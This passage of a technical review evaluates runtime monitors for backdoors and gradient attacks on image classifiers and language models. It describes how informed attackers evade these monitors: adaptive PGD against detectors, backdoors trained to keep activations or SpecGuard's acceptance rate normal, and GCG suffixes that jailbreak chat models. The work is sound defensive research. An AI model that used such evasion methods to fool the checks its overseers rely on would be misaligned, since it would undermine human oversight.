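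|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.3% | 20.7% | 88.7% |
| 10% | 99.7% | 26.0% | 84.7% |
| 25% | 99.9% | 44.5% | 71.7% |
| 50% | 99.95% | 68.5% | 48.7% |

At a 5% false-positive rate, the attacker's joint success rate rose from under 1% to 79%. Even a monitor strict enough to reject half of all clean images lets through 31% of attacks.

The true robust accuracy may be lower still. Yun and colleagues tried three weights, and the largest, λ = 1, produced the strongest attack, so a larger weight might have produced a stronger one. They acknowledge that they have not tested stronger attacks or more restarts. Their other adaptive attack, Orthogonal-PGD, left robust accuracy at 33.7% at the same budget and false-positive rate. This is 13 percentage points higher than under the λ = 1 attack, so testing with Orthogonal-PGD alone would have overstated robustness.

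They also ran SimBA, an attack that uses no gradients, to check whether misleading gradients had made the detector look strong. SimBA reduced the model's accuracy to 5.5%, but robust accuracy with the detector was 97.6%. This is limited evidence of the detector's strength because SimBA queried only the model's outputs and never the detector's score, so it was another static attack. A proper check would use a gradient-free search on the joint objective.

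Still, the detector makes the attacker's task harder. On images that ordinary PGD had already pushed to a wrong label, the direction that lowered the recovery score strongly opposed the direction that kept the label wrong, with a median cosine similarity of −0.76. On clean images, the median was only −0.03. An attacker who considers the detector from the first step may therefore find a path on which evading it conflicts less with keeping the label wrong. Combining the scores also helped, since under Orthogonal-PGD a detector with only one of them had a robust accuracy of about 17%, half that of the full detector.

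The detector did much better on a model trained to resist perturbations, with 93% robust accuracy at a 5% false-positive rate. Robust accuracy was only 83% for the resistant model described earlier. Yun and colleagues don't explain the gap, but the model itself probably provides much of the protection in both cases.

### UniGuard's adaptive test

Fu and colleagues also tested UniGuard against an attacker who knows how it works. UniGuard summarises an image's path through the layers in 60 numbers, and the attacker had to keep this summary within a distance of 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ of the clean original's. In attacks starting from 2,000 clean images, this constraint cut the success rate against the model from 85% to 16%. At a preset false-positive rate of 5%, UniGuard detected 87.25% of the adaptive JSMA images, compared with 99.95% of static ones on a clean model. The measured false-positive rate was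 7.56%.

If the 16% applies to JSMA and the detection rate covers only successful images, the joint success rate is

0.16 × (1 − 0.8725) = 0.020

or about 41 of the 2,000 images. The same calculation for the static attack gives 0.04%, about one image. Knowing the monitor made the attacker roughly 50 times as successful, though 98% of attempts still failed.

These figures are for JSMA, which changes a few pixels a lot. Fu and colleagues report no adaptive result for PGD, which can adjust every pixel slightly and so has many more ways to keep the summary steady.

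The attack may also have been too weak. It required an image's summary to be almost exactly the same as its original's, although any normal summary would pass the monitor. This strict condition could have kept the attack from changing the label, as a large λ usually did in the *TriScore* tests. Fu and colleagues report only one distance limit, so it is unclear whether a looser one would have raised the joint success rate.

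The 87% detection rate is hard to reconcile with the distance limit. UniGuard's later steps use only the summary, so an attacked image whose summary nearly matches its original's should get nearly the same score. UniGuard should have flagged about 8% of these images. Perhaps summaries of clean images also differ by only tiny amounts, or perhaps the attacked images no longer met the limit when the real monitor processed them. UMAP, which reduces each layer's output before the encoder, could cause the second problem because it has no simple gradient, and Fu and colleagues don't explain how the attack handled it. Comparing the attacker's copy of the monitor with the deployed one would help settle this.

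The rise in false positives is also puzzling, because an evasion attack doesn't alter clean inputs and so can't change a fixed monitor's false-positive rate. Fu and colleagues may have refitted UniGuard or used different clean images. Either way, a threshold that actually gave 5% false positives would probably have caught fewer attacks.

Keeping part of the monitor secret helped only a little. When the attacker had to train a substitute encoder whose summaries differed in size from the monitor's, detection rose to 90.6% and the joint success rate fell to about 1.5%. In a similar test on backdoors, the attacker trained the model to keep the summaries of triggered and clean images close together. UniGuard detected 89.4% of the triggered images, with a false-positive rate of 8.3%.

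### Detection and classification are nearly equally hard

Theory also gives reason to doubt claims of near-perfect detection. Tramèr proved that anyone with a detector robust at budget ε can build an equally robust classifier at budget ε/2. Here a detector means the whole system, which either labels an input or rejects it. It is robust on a clean image x if it labels x correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every image within ε of x.

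The classifier works as follows on an image x′ that an attacker has moved by up to ε/2:

1. Run the detector on x′, and if it gives a label, use that label.
2. If the detector rejects x′, search all images within ε/2 of x′ for one that it accepts.
3. Use the label that the detector gives to that image.

The search always finds an image, because the clean image x is within ε/2 of x′ and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is also within ε/2 of x′, so it is at most ε from x. The detector is robust at that distance, so if it accepts the image, the label it gives must be correct.

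The search makes this classifier too slow to use. With a detector budget of 8/255, the search covers changes of up to four brightness levels in each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values, or as many as 9³⁰⁷² images. But the classifier needs no training data beyond what the detector used. Tramèr argues that a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does, so it would be surprising if even a slow classifier were far better than the best ones known.

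Readers can use this to quickly check whether a paper's claimed results are plausible. Subtracting the detector's false-positive rate, its miss rate and the model's error on clean images from 100% gives a lower bound on the robust accuracy that the paper implies, provided its attacks were the strongest possible. Readers can then compare this bound with the accuracy of the best robust classifier at half the attack budget.

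On a clean model, UniGuard had a false-positive rate of 0.9% and missed 2.7% of PGD attacks. If the model misclassifies 6% of clean images, these rates imply a robust accuracy of about 90% at 8/255, which in turn implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. When Tramèr wrote, the best CIFAR-10 classifier trained without extra data reached about 79%. The static results in *A Few Large Shifts* imply about 88%, which is also above 79%, but the adaptive attack reduced that detector's robust accuracy to 21%.

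Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors, and for 12 of them the results implied a classifier far more robust than any known. One was NIC, whose CIFAR-10 results at 4/255 imply a robust accuracy of at least 96% at 2/255, where the best classifier reached 85%. A Mahalanobis detector also failed the check. Most of the papers had tested only static attacks, and researchers later broke many of these detectors with stronger ones.

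The theorem doesn't prove any of the reported detection rates wrong. UniGuard may well catch 97% of ordinary PGD images, which is useful if attackers don't know about it. But the check makes it implausible that UniGuard would catch 97% of whatever an informed attacker could find. Detection can still be worthwhile, because Tramèr also proved the converse, that a robust classifier at ε/2 yields a slow but robust detector at ε. Rejecting inputs can therefore double the budget a system withstands. Defences with mathematical guarantees fit this pattern closely. On CIFAR-10, one classifier has a guaranteed robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and one detector has 37% at 8/255.

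The proof also requires a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality. The usual measure of a patch, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, does not obey it, so the theorem does not limit how well a monitor can detect a trigger such as BadNet's white square.

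## Ways to make a backdoor monitor catch gradient attacks

If a backdoor monitor misses PGD, the defender can change the model, retrain the monitor, or add another source of evidence. One way to change the model is to deliberately plant a backdoor so that gradient attacks produce inputs that are easy to recognise.

### Trapdoors

A trapdoor is a backdoor that the defender plants. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Gotta Catch ’Em All*, reasoned that PGD looks for whatever small change raises the score of a wrong label fastest. If the model has learned to respond strongly to a faint pattern, the easiest change may be one that acts on the network like that pattern. The defender already knows what the pattern does to the activations and can watch for it. The method has four steps:

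1. Choose a pattern Δ for each label t that needs protection. To protect every label, Shan and colleagues used five small squares of random colours, scattered differently for each label. The squares are faint: in most tests each affected pixel moved only a tenth of the way towards the pattern's colour, or at most about 25 brightness levels.
2. Train the model on clean images with their correct labels and on patterned copies with the label t. The training loss is L(x, y) + λ · L(x + Δ, t), where λ sets the weight of the trapdoor.
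3. Run many patterned images through the trained model and average their activations just before the output layer. This average, S, is the trapdoor's signature.
4. At run time, compute the cosine similarity between an input's activations and the signature for its predicted label, and flag the input if the similarity is above a threshold set on clean images.

Suppose the signature is (4, 0, 3). An attacked image with activations (5, 1, 3) has a similarity of 0.98 and sets off the alarm, while a clean image with activations (1, 4, 1) has a similarity of 0.33 and passes. Unlike most monitors in earlier sections, which flag inputs far from normal, this one flags inputs close to a known abnormal example.

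Shan and colleagues tested six attacks, all aimed at a chosen wrong label. PGD ran for 100 steps with a budget of 8/255. These are the detection rates at a 5% false-positive rate with a trapdoor for every label:

| Data set | PGD | Lowest rate among the six attacks | Clean accuracy without and with trapdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 94.1% (FGSM) | 99.2%, 98.6% |
| Traffic signs | 98.1% | 95.6% (Carlini-Wagner) | 97.3%, 96.3% |
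| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 94.0% (Carlini-Wagner and a variant of it) | 87.3%, 86.9% |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 100% | 94.8% (FGSM) | 99.4%, 98.8% |

At a 2% false-positive rate, the lowest detection rate was 88.3%. Accuracy fell by at most about one percentage point, and training took up to 50% longer. When an attacker trained a substitute on the outputs of a traffic-sign model, the substitute also learned the trapdoor, and the detector caught more than 95% of the attacks made with the substitute.

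The formal argument is weaker than these results. Shan and colleagues assume that the trapdoor works on any image with probability at least 1 − μ. They prove that if an attacked image has nearly the same activations as a trapdoored one, the attack also succeeds with probability at least 1 − μ. If the attacker's images come from a different source than the defender's, the bound falls to 1 − (μ + ρ), where ρ measures how much the two sources differ. They also treat two sets of activations with a cosine similarity near 1 as nearly equal, although one could be twice as large as the other.

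More importantly, detection requires that successful attacks imitate the trapdoor, but the theorem shows only the converse, that imitating the trapdoor is enough for an attack to succeed. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved what detection requires, and rely on their experiments for it.

Niu and colleagues prove part of the missing direction for a much simpler model. In a linear classifier with a backdoor, at least a minimum share of any adversarial perturbation must point along the trigger. Even with unlimited poisoned images, the guaranteed share is only about 0.38, where 1 would mean that the perturbation and the trigger point the same way. That is far more than chance in an image with thousands of pixels, but an attack could still point mostly in other directions.

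An attacked image might also match the signature simply because the model has given it the label t, since activations just before the output depend heavily on the predicted label. Shan and colleagues found no clear gap between clean and attacked images on a model without a trapdoor, but the pattern doesn't change the label in that model, so the comparison can't rule this out. The tests that protected every label are more convincing. The detector compared each clean image with the signature for its own predicted label, so a detector that recognised only labels would have flagged nearly all the clean images.

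Protecting one label takes far fewer resources but catches only attacks that make the model predict that label. Earlier experiments on backdoored ResNet-18 models showed that an untargeted attack may rarely do so.

Attackers who knew about the trapdoors later got past the basic version of the defence.

Researchers have since adapted the idea to other problems. *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY* (2020) plants trap words in text classifiers, *Trap-MID* (2024) uses trapdoors against attacks that reconstruct private training data, and *HoneypotNet* (2025) plants a backdoor in any copy that a thief trains on the original model's outputs.

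Two recent papers return to evasion attacks. In one, *Turning Swords into Shields*, Sun and Sun (2026) add a decoy module with deliberate weaknesses to an existing model and report better results than leading defences on many benchmarks. The module is meant to work against attackers who know about the defence, which the 2020 version failed to do.

In *TrapSuffix*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) apply traps to language models, where an attacker searches for a string of text that makes the model answer a harmful request. They fine-tune the model to steer this search toward strings that rarely work. They report that the average attack success rate was below 0.01% and that they could trace 87.9% of attacks on average by the traps' fingerprints. The paper shows that researchers still use traps, but it is little evidence about PGD on images, because the defence reads no activations and the attacker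 can't make small changes to pixel values.

### Adding a second detector

A defender who can't retrain the model can leave the backdoor monitor as it is and run a detector for adversarial examples beside it. The system then raises an alarm when either one flags an input. If the two have false-positive rates α₁ and α₂ and their false alarms are independent, the combined rate is

1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)

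If each monitor has a 1% false-positive rate and their errors are independent, the combined rate is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. The actual rate could range from 1%, if both monitors flag exactly the same clean images, to 2%, if they never flag the same one. Some overlap is likely, because a very dark or blurred photograph may trigger both. To keep the combined rate at 1%, each monitor's threshold would have to be set for a false-positive rate of about 0.5%, and each would then catch fewer attacks.

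Published results for adversarial-example detectors often use looser thresholds than 1%. Shan and colleagues ran three older ones for comparison, with these results on CIFAR-10:

| Detector | False-positive rate | PGD | FGSM | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 5% | 69% | 33% | 100% |
| MagNet, which checks images with networks trained on clean data | 7.4% | 95% | 100% | 88% |
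| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 5% | 95% | 92% | 90% |

Adding the last of these to a backdoor monitor with a 1% false-positive rate would raise the combined rate to about 5.95%, which is 59,500 false alarms per million clean inputs instead of 10,000. The 95% also doesn't hold against every attack. When Shan and colleagues made the Carlini-Wagner attack push images further into the wrong class, local intrinsic dimensionality detected fewer than 2% of them on every data set.

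Requiring both monitors to agree would cut false alarms to about 0.01% if they were independent, but the pair would miss any attack that only one of them catches. Suppose the backdoor monitor catches 99% of triggers and 20% of PGD images, and the other monitor catches 95% of PGD images and few triggers. Together they would catch at most 20% of PGD images. If an alarm from either were enough, they would catch at least 95%.

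The combined rates should be measured directly by running both monitors on the same fresh clean images and the same attacks. The fair comparison is with a single monitor that handles both threats. UniGuard handled both at a preset false-positive rate of 1%, though only in tests by its designers. A pair of monitors that needs a 6% false-positive rate to do the same is a poor substitute, unless it performs better against other attacks.

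### Training the monitor on PGD images

A defender can also train the monitor to tell PGD images from clean ones. This usually improves detection of the attack in the training set, because the monitor learns which direction to check. The training may also make the monitor unable to detect changes in other directions.

The two-neuron layer from the section on scoring rules shows how large the effect can be. Suppose PGD always shifts an input's activations by three standard deviations in the positive direction along the first axis. At a 1% false-positive rate, a Mahalanobis monitor catches about 55% of these inputs, and a monitor trained to measure only that shift catches 75%. If a new attack moves activations by the same amount along the second axis, the Mahalanobis monitor still catches about 55%, but the trained monitor catches only 1%, the same as its false-positive rate. If the new attack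 moves them in the negative direction along the first axis, the trained monitor catches almost none.

*AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026) raises the same objection to malware detectors that learn from known attacks, because these detectors need constant retraining as attackers change their methods. The concern also applies to images. On CIFAR-10, the verifier network described earlier missed nearly all successful images from a Carlini-Wagner attack with a different kind of budget, even though its training included adaptive attacks.

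A defender can estimate how well the monitor will catch new attacks by leaving one attack out of the training set at a time and testing on it. The left-out attack should differ from the others in more than its settings. A monitor trained on PGD at 8/255 will probably recognise PGD at 6/255, but that is little evidence that it will recognise DeepFool or an attack that uses only the model's outputs. Keeping the original anomaly score and adding the trained monitor as a second detector is also sensible, though it adds the false alarms calculated above.

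### Adversarial training of the model

In adversarial training, the defender replaces clean images with PGD-perturbed versions that keep their correct labels. Fewer attacks then succeed, whether or not the monitor detects them.

Weng, Lee and Wu reported a serious side effect of adversarial training in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020). They put a small patch on some training images of one class, left the labels correct, and trained one model normally and another adversarially on the same poisoned data. They then tested how often the patch made each model assign images of other classes to the patched class.

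| Data set | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Standard | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

Adversarial training also made smaller attacks more successful. On CIFAR-10, a single-pixel trigger worked 31% of the time after standard training and 70% after adversarial training. With only 1% poisoning, the original patch's success rate rose from 15% to 89%.

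Weng and colleagues explain this by what each model learns. PGD removes faint but useful cues during training, so the model relies more on features that survive perturbation. A patch that survives and always appears with the same label is such a feature. This can't be the full explanation, because adversarial training also strengthened a trigger that only removes the blue from a small area, which they consider a fragile feature.

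The patch in this experiment is deliberately weak because the poisoned images keep their correct labels. Adversarial training is dangerous here because it makes this hard-to-spot poisoning effective. It could not strengthen a similar patch used with wrong labels, which already worked on 100% of CIFAR-10 images after standard training.

Later experiments narrowed the finding. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) reports backdoor success of at most 5% with PGD training, against 100% with standard training. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2022; not the group that designed STRIP) replies directly to Weng and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, Gao and Wu's group also found that backdoor success with a patch rose as the training budget grew to 12/255. At 16/255, success fell to nearly zero, but clean accuracy was only about 70%.

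The type of perturbation mattered more than its size. Training on images with slightly displaced pixels cut the patch's success from 100% to 3%, with 84% clean accuracy, but a blended picture still worked about 80% of the time. L∞ training at 4/255 cut the blended picture's success from 98% to 5% but failed against patches. This is probably because adversarial training weakens triggers that its own perturbations can distort. Small changes in brightness can disrupt a faint picture but not a bright patch.

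Since a defender doesn't know the trigger, Gao and colleagues combined both types of perturbation. Across seven backdoors on CIFAR-10, the backdoors' average success rate fell from 97% to 2.4%, and clean accuracy fell from 94% to 82%. On CIFAR-100, the success rate fell from 98% to 5.5% and accuracy from 76% to 56%, a large loss for most uses. This version used an L∞ budget of only 2/255, and they don't report its accuracy under PGD, so it may not offer much protection at 8/255.

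Adversarial training also doesn't reliably remove weaknesses that arise without an attacker. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) searched adversarially trained ImageNet models for natural backdoors, which are patterns that act like triggers although nobody planted them. One search found patterns that worked only 20% of the time on a model with a moderate training budget, but another found a pattern that worked 60% of the time on a model with a larger budget.

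The timing of adversarial training matters too. Weng and colleagues trained on poisoned data from the start. Niu and colleagues instead fine-tune a finished model on its own adversarial examples, with correct labels, using a small data set that they filter for poison as they go. Since these examples often resemble triggered images, the fine-tuning trains the model to ignore the trigger and also makes it more resistant to PGD. It would probably erase a trapdoor for the same reason, so a defender can't simply combine the two methods.

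The defender has to refit the monitor after any of this retraining, and the refitted monitor may do worse, as the Mahalanobis monitor did on an adversarially trained classifier. Weng and colleagues also tested two methods that search training data for poisoned images. At 5% poisoning on ImageNet, both methods found all the poisoned images after standard training but only about half after adversarial training. But the poisoned images had wrong labels in the standard training test and correct labels in the adversarial one, so the training method may not explain the whole drop.

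### Signals outside the activations

Some device owners can't inspect the model their device runs, for example when a car camera uses a vendor's locked software. AdvScan, a detector from Paul and Zuzak, uses the chip's power consumption instead of activations. It measures the voltage across a small resistor while the chip computes the model's last layer, filters the signal, and correlates it with a reference signal for the predicted class. A statistical test then compares this correlation with the correlations for about 100 clean inputs.

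Paul and Zuzak tested AdvScan on two microcontrollers running small models that classify digits, CIFAR-10 images and spoken words, which they attacked with FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner. Across 318,400 clean and attacked inputs, AdvScan missed 40 attacks and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 99.987%. It added about 1.6 milliseconds to each prediction.

These are the best figures of any detector discussed so far, but they don't fit the published test. AdvScan flags an input when the test's p-value is below 0.00001. The formula divides by the standard error of the average clean correlation, which with 100 clean inputs is a tenth of the standard deviation across individual inputs. A clean input would therefore be flagged if its correlation was more than about 0.47 standard deviations from the average, as about 64% of normally distributed values are. Since no false alarms were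 reported, the software seems to have used a different calculation. The figures justify trying the method, but not relying on it until someone repeats the test.

AdvScan must be recalibrated for each new chip or model and as a device ages, and it can't tell an attack from a hardware fault. To simulate an attacker who knows about the detector, Paul and Zuzak only shrank the perturbation until the alarm stopped. They didn't search for a perturbation of the same size that keeps the power signal looking normal.

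### Which choice suits which situation

| Situation | Reasonable choice | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| The defender trains the model and expects attackers who don't know about the defence | A trapdoor for every label, with a signature matcher | Up to 50% more training time; results only at false-positive rates of 2% and 5% |
| The defender can read activations but can't retrain the model | A second detector beside the backdoor monitor, or one monitor that handles both attacks | False alarms add up: two independent monitors at 1% give 1.99% |
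| One known type of attack causes most of the trouble | A monitor trained on that attack, with the original anomaly score kept as well | Can miss new attacks almost completely |
| The training data are trustworthy and wrong answers are costly | Adversarial training, then a refitted monitor | About 11 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 17 on ImageNet |
| The training data may contain poison | Adversarial training with several types of perturbation, or fine-tuning on filtered data, followed by tests with several triggers | About 13 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the combined method; L∞ training alone can strengthen a patch backdoor |
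| The model is a locked program on a small device | Power monitoring | Calibration for each device and model; no independent test |

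## The same test on language models

Almost all the evidence so far comes from image classifiers, where an attacker can change every pixel slightly. Text doesn't allow this, so testing a monitor on a language model requires a different attack and different controls. A 2026 study tested a monitor, developed mainly on backdoors, against prompts found with gradients. The monitor caught most of them, but at false-positive rates of 13% to 22%.

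### Gradient attacks on text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that the later layers process. PGD can change a pixel from 100 to 102 and still have a valid pixel, but it can't work on tokens directly because there is no token a small step away from "cat". *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024), a paper on choosing trigger words for backdoors, describes the same obstacle.

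Attackers get around it in two ways. The first is to use the gradient to pick promising token swaps, then run the model to see which ones work. The best-known such attack, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), appends a string of tokens to a request that the model would normally refuse, and searches for a string that makes the model comply. The string it finds usually looks like gibberish.

The second is to perturb the embeddings, much as PGD perturbs pixels. The altered embeddings generally don't correspond to any text, so only someone who can feed numbers directly into the model can use this attack. A user of a chat service can't do that, and someone who runs their own copy of the model could switch the monitor off. Attacks on embeddings are therefore mainly useful for stress tests.

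Detection rates also mean something different for GCG prompts than for PGD images. The GCG suffix is plainly visible, with no equivalent of a budget of 8/255 to keep the input looking ordinary, and the request is usually harmful even without the suffix. A monitor may therefore flag the prompt for its strange text or unusual topic, whether or not the attack has changed the model's behaviour.

### How activation monitors do on triggers

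Lyons Keenan and colleagues compared five monitors on backdoored language models: Mahalanobis distance, its variant Mahalanobis++, TED, functional attribution, and an autoencoder that learns to reconstruct clean activations and flags inputs whose activations it reconstructs badly. In the simpler backdoor, a fixed tag in the prompt made the model reply with a hostile sentence. In the other, each prompt began with a short biography of the user, and the model gave the same hostile reply if the biography described a software engineer. The table gives AUROCs for only the prompts on which the model behaved as it was trained to.

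| Trigger | Model | Training examples | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | Autoencoder | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | Gemma 2 2B | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| Tag | Gemma 2 2B | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Tag | Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.682 | 0.455 | 0.987 |
| Tag | Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
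| Biography | Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |

The four monitors that read activations did well on the tag once the model had learned the backdoor thoroughly, but much worse on the biographies. The hostile reply was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the trigger. This is probably because the tag is a strange string that never appears in the trusted set, while the biographies look much alike. But the tag's strangeness can't explain everything, because the scores rose with further training while the tag stayed the same.

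Functional attribution's performance hardly dropped, but the only adversarial examples Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested it on were images. They also point out that attackers can make activations look normal to a monitor while the model still misbehaves.

Results also vary with the model and the task. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) give the full results of EleutherAI's experiments with models that follow an unreliable rule when certain names appear. No detector worked across all models and tasks. The best offline detector averaged an AUROC of 0.94 on Mistral 7B but only 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B. On Llama, average scores were below 0.8 for every task except arithmetic, and many were close to chance.

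EleutherAI traced much of this variation to how far apart the two groups of prompts lay in the model's layers. It measured this separation as the squared distance between the group averages divided by the total variance. The groups were closer together in Llama, although Llama still clearly followed the unreliable rule. EleutherAI called the results discouraging and gave the work a lower priority.

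Johnston and colleagues' first data sets used one name for normal behaviour and another for the unreliable rule. When they used many names for each, detection got worse or stayed the same on every task but one. The detectors had apparently been recognising the names as well as the change in behaviour, much as a monitor might recognise a gibberish suffix.

Other recent monitors do well on triggers, but there is less reason to expect them to catch gradient-found prompts. *Watch the Weights* (2025) reports flagging 93% to 100% of triggered prompts at a false-positive rate below 1%. Its monitor checks for directions that fine-tuning added to the model, and a GCG prompt can work without them. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) searches for a signal common to many backdoors in the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents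 activations as combinations of a few features. The best single feature detected unfamiliar backdoors with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.87, depending on the model.

Some triggers may make a prompt look more normal. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) examined backdoors that make Llama-2-7B-Chat answer harmful requests. In the first layer, triggered requests had activations similar to those of other harmful requests, but in deeper layers their activations moved towards those of harmless requests. A monitor that measures distance from harmless prompts could therefore give a harmful request a lower score with the trigger than without it.

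### SpecGuard reads outputs, not activations

Wen, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuard*, describe their detector as a "runtime activation monitor", but it doesn't read any layer's values. "Activation" here most likely refers to a backdoor becoming active. The detector uses speculative decoding, a common way to speed up text generation in which a small draft model proposes the next few tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. The chance that the large model accepts a proposed token is

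acceptance = Σ min( p(x), q(x) )

where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the large and small models give to token x, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Suppose the small model gives "yes" 0.6 and "no" 0.4, while the large one gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The acceptance rate is 0.6 + 0.1, or 0.7. If a trigger makes the large model put 0.95 on a token that the small model considers almost impossible, acceptance falls to about 0.05 at most. SpecGuard flags responses with an unusual acceptance rate.

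This signal uses only the two models' output probabilities, and it is available only once the large model has started to answer. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 1-billion-parameter draft model, SpecGuard's AUROC was between 0.929 and 0.974 on four backdoors. When set to catch 95% of triggered prompts, it also flagged 3% to 10% of clean ones. On a backdoor that subtly promoted a brand, the AUROC was only 0.572, because the replies were close to the small model's predictions.

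Wen and colleagues also trained backdoors to evade SpecGuard and concluded that an attacker can't both succeed often and be hard to detect. One of their results seems to contradict this. When they trained the large model to stay close to the small one on triggered prompts, the backdoor still worked 92% of the time and the AUROC fell to 0.557.

The SpecGuard evaluation did not include gradient-found prompts. SpecGuard might catch a suffix that makes the large model comply while the small one still predicts a refusal. But if the suffix affects both models in the same way, the acceptance rate may hardly change.

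### A backdoor monitor on gradient-found prompts

The closest equivalent to the PGD tests on images comes from Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*. Their monitor, LCF, reads the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything:

1. Subtract each layer's activations from those of the next layer, to get the change that each layer makes.
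2. Score each change by its Mahalanobis distance from the changes on clean prompts, treating neurons as independent.
3. Put the layers' scores on a common scale, and combine them with a second Mahalanobis distance that accounts for how the layers vary together.
4. Flag the prompt if the result is above the 90th percentile for 200 clean prompts. To avoid a threshold that is too low, LCF scores each clean prompt with a version fitted on the other 199.

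Min and colleagues mainly tested backdoors, using seven methods to plant two behaviours in each of four models. They then applied the same procedure to the four models without backdoors, using 200 GCG prompts. As a control, they ran 100 harmful requests with no suffix.

| Model | Triggered prompts flagged | GCG prompts flagged | Harmful requests without a suffix flagged | Clean prompts flagged | AUROC on GCG |
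|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 90.6% | 65.5% | 27% | 13.0% | 0.864 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.1% | 84.5% | 65% | 16.5% | 0.912 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.3% | 99.0% | 61% | 17.0% | 0.976 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 93.2% | 99.0% | 92% | 22.0% | 0.972 |

The first column of results comes from the backdoored copies, which had their own thresholds and false-positive rates averaging 12% to 16%. For Llama and the larger Qwen, the column includes one backdoor each that Min and colleagues leave out of their main averages because the model misbehaved even on clean prompts. Without those backdoors, the rates in this column are 95.8% for Llama and 98.7% for the larger Qwen.

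So a monitor developed mainly on backdoors can also flag gradient-found prompts on models that have no backdoor. But the threshold allows a fairly high false-positive rate. If clean and GCG scores were normally distributed with equal spread, the AUROCs would imply that, at a 1% false-positive rate, the monitor detects about 22% of attacks on Llama and 65% to 68% on Gemma and the larger Qwen. The same assumption roughly reproduces the detection rates measured at the actual thresholds, which makes these estimates more credible, though real scores may behave differently in the tails.

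The control shows that LCF often reacts to the request itself. On the larger Qwen, it flagged 92% of harmful requests with no suffix, so the suffix could add at most eight percentage points. The suffix mattered more on Llama, where adding it raised the rate from 27% to 65.5%.

That rise may still have little to do with the model's decision to comply. GCG prompts produced their largest deviations in the first six layers, which Min and colleagues attribute to the unusual tokens. A random string of the same length might deviate just as much, but they don't report testing one. The detection rates cover all 200 prompts, whether or not the model complied. The prompts came from JailbreakBench, a public collection, so the suffixes were probably not optimised for these four models, and many may have failed to make them comply.

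Successful suffixes could be easier or harder to detect than failed ones. If a suffix works by making a harmful request look harmless in the middle layers, as the triggers in Llama-2-7B-Chat did, success could lower part of the score.

LCF usually detected backdoors best in the middle or late layers, so a monitor that reads only a late layer because it works on triggers might miss many GCG prompts, which deviate earlier. Backdoor signals can also start early. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that the signal from its triggers formed in the first 10% to 20% of layers. It then travelled in directions separate from those the model normally uses to represent language, so a search for language-like features in the middle layers would miss it.

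LCF also needs clean prompts similar to the ones it will see in use. Min and colleagues found that a threshold set on general instructions did not carry over to questions about emails or code. Only their backdoor experiments included attackers who knew about LCF, so its performance against a suffix search that also minimizes LCF's score is unknown.

*Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports higher detection rates for GCG, with accuracies of 87% to 100% on GCG prompts for detectors that read activations. These results don't necessarily show that backdoor monitors transfer, because the researchers trained a separate classifier for each threat, and the one for harmful requests had 100 GCG prompts in its training set.

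### UniGuard on word substitutions

UniGuard has also detected both triggers and adversarial examples in text, but on a much easier problem. Fu and colleagues used RoBERTa, a language model with about 125 million parameters, to label film reviews as positive or negative. The trigger was the word "do" at the start of a review. With the false-positive rate set at 1%, UniGuard flagged 97.9% of 400 triggered reviews and more than 97.2% of adversarial ones.

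Two attacks produced the adversarial reviews. PWWS replaces words with synonyms, choosing them by their effect on the model's output. TextBugger makes small changes to words, such as misspellings, and Fu and colleagues used the version that doesn't need access to the model's internals. Neither attack relied on gradients. The model also only had to choose between two labels, whereas a chat model writes open-ended text. The result suggests that UniGuard's approach isn't limited to images, but it is weak evidence about GCG.

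### What a stronger test would need

A more convincing test would optimise suffixes against the monitored model itself and report detection separately for those that make it comply. It would run the same monitor on a clean and a backdoored copy, with a threshold that flags at most 1% of ordinary prompts from the intended service. Three controls would help to separate the possible causes of an alarm:

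- the same harmful request without the suffix, which measures the effect of the topic
- a harmless request with the same suffix, which measures the effect of the strange text
- the harmful request with random tokens of the same length, which shows whether the optimised suffix has any effect beyond its strangeness

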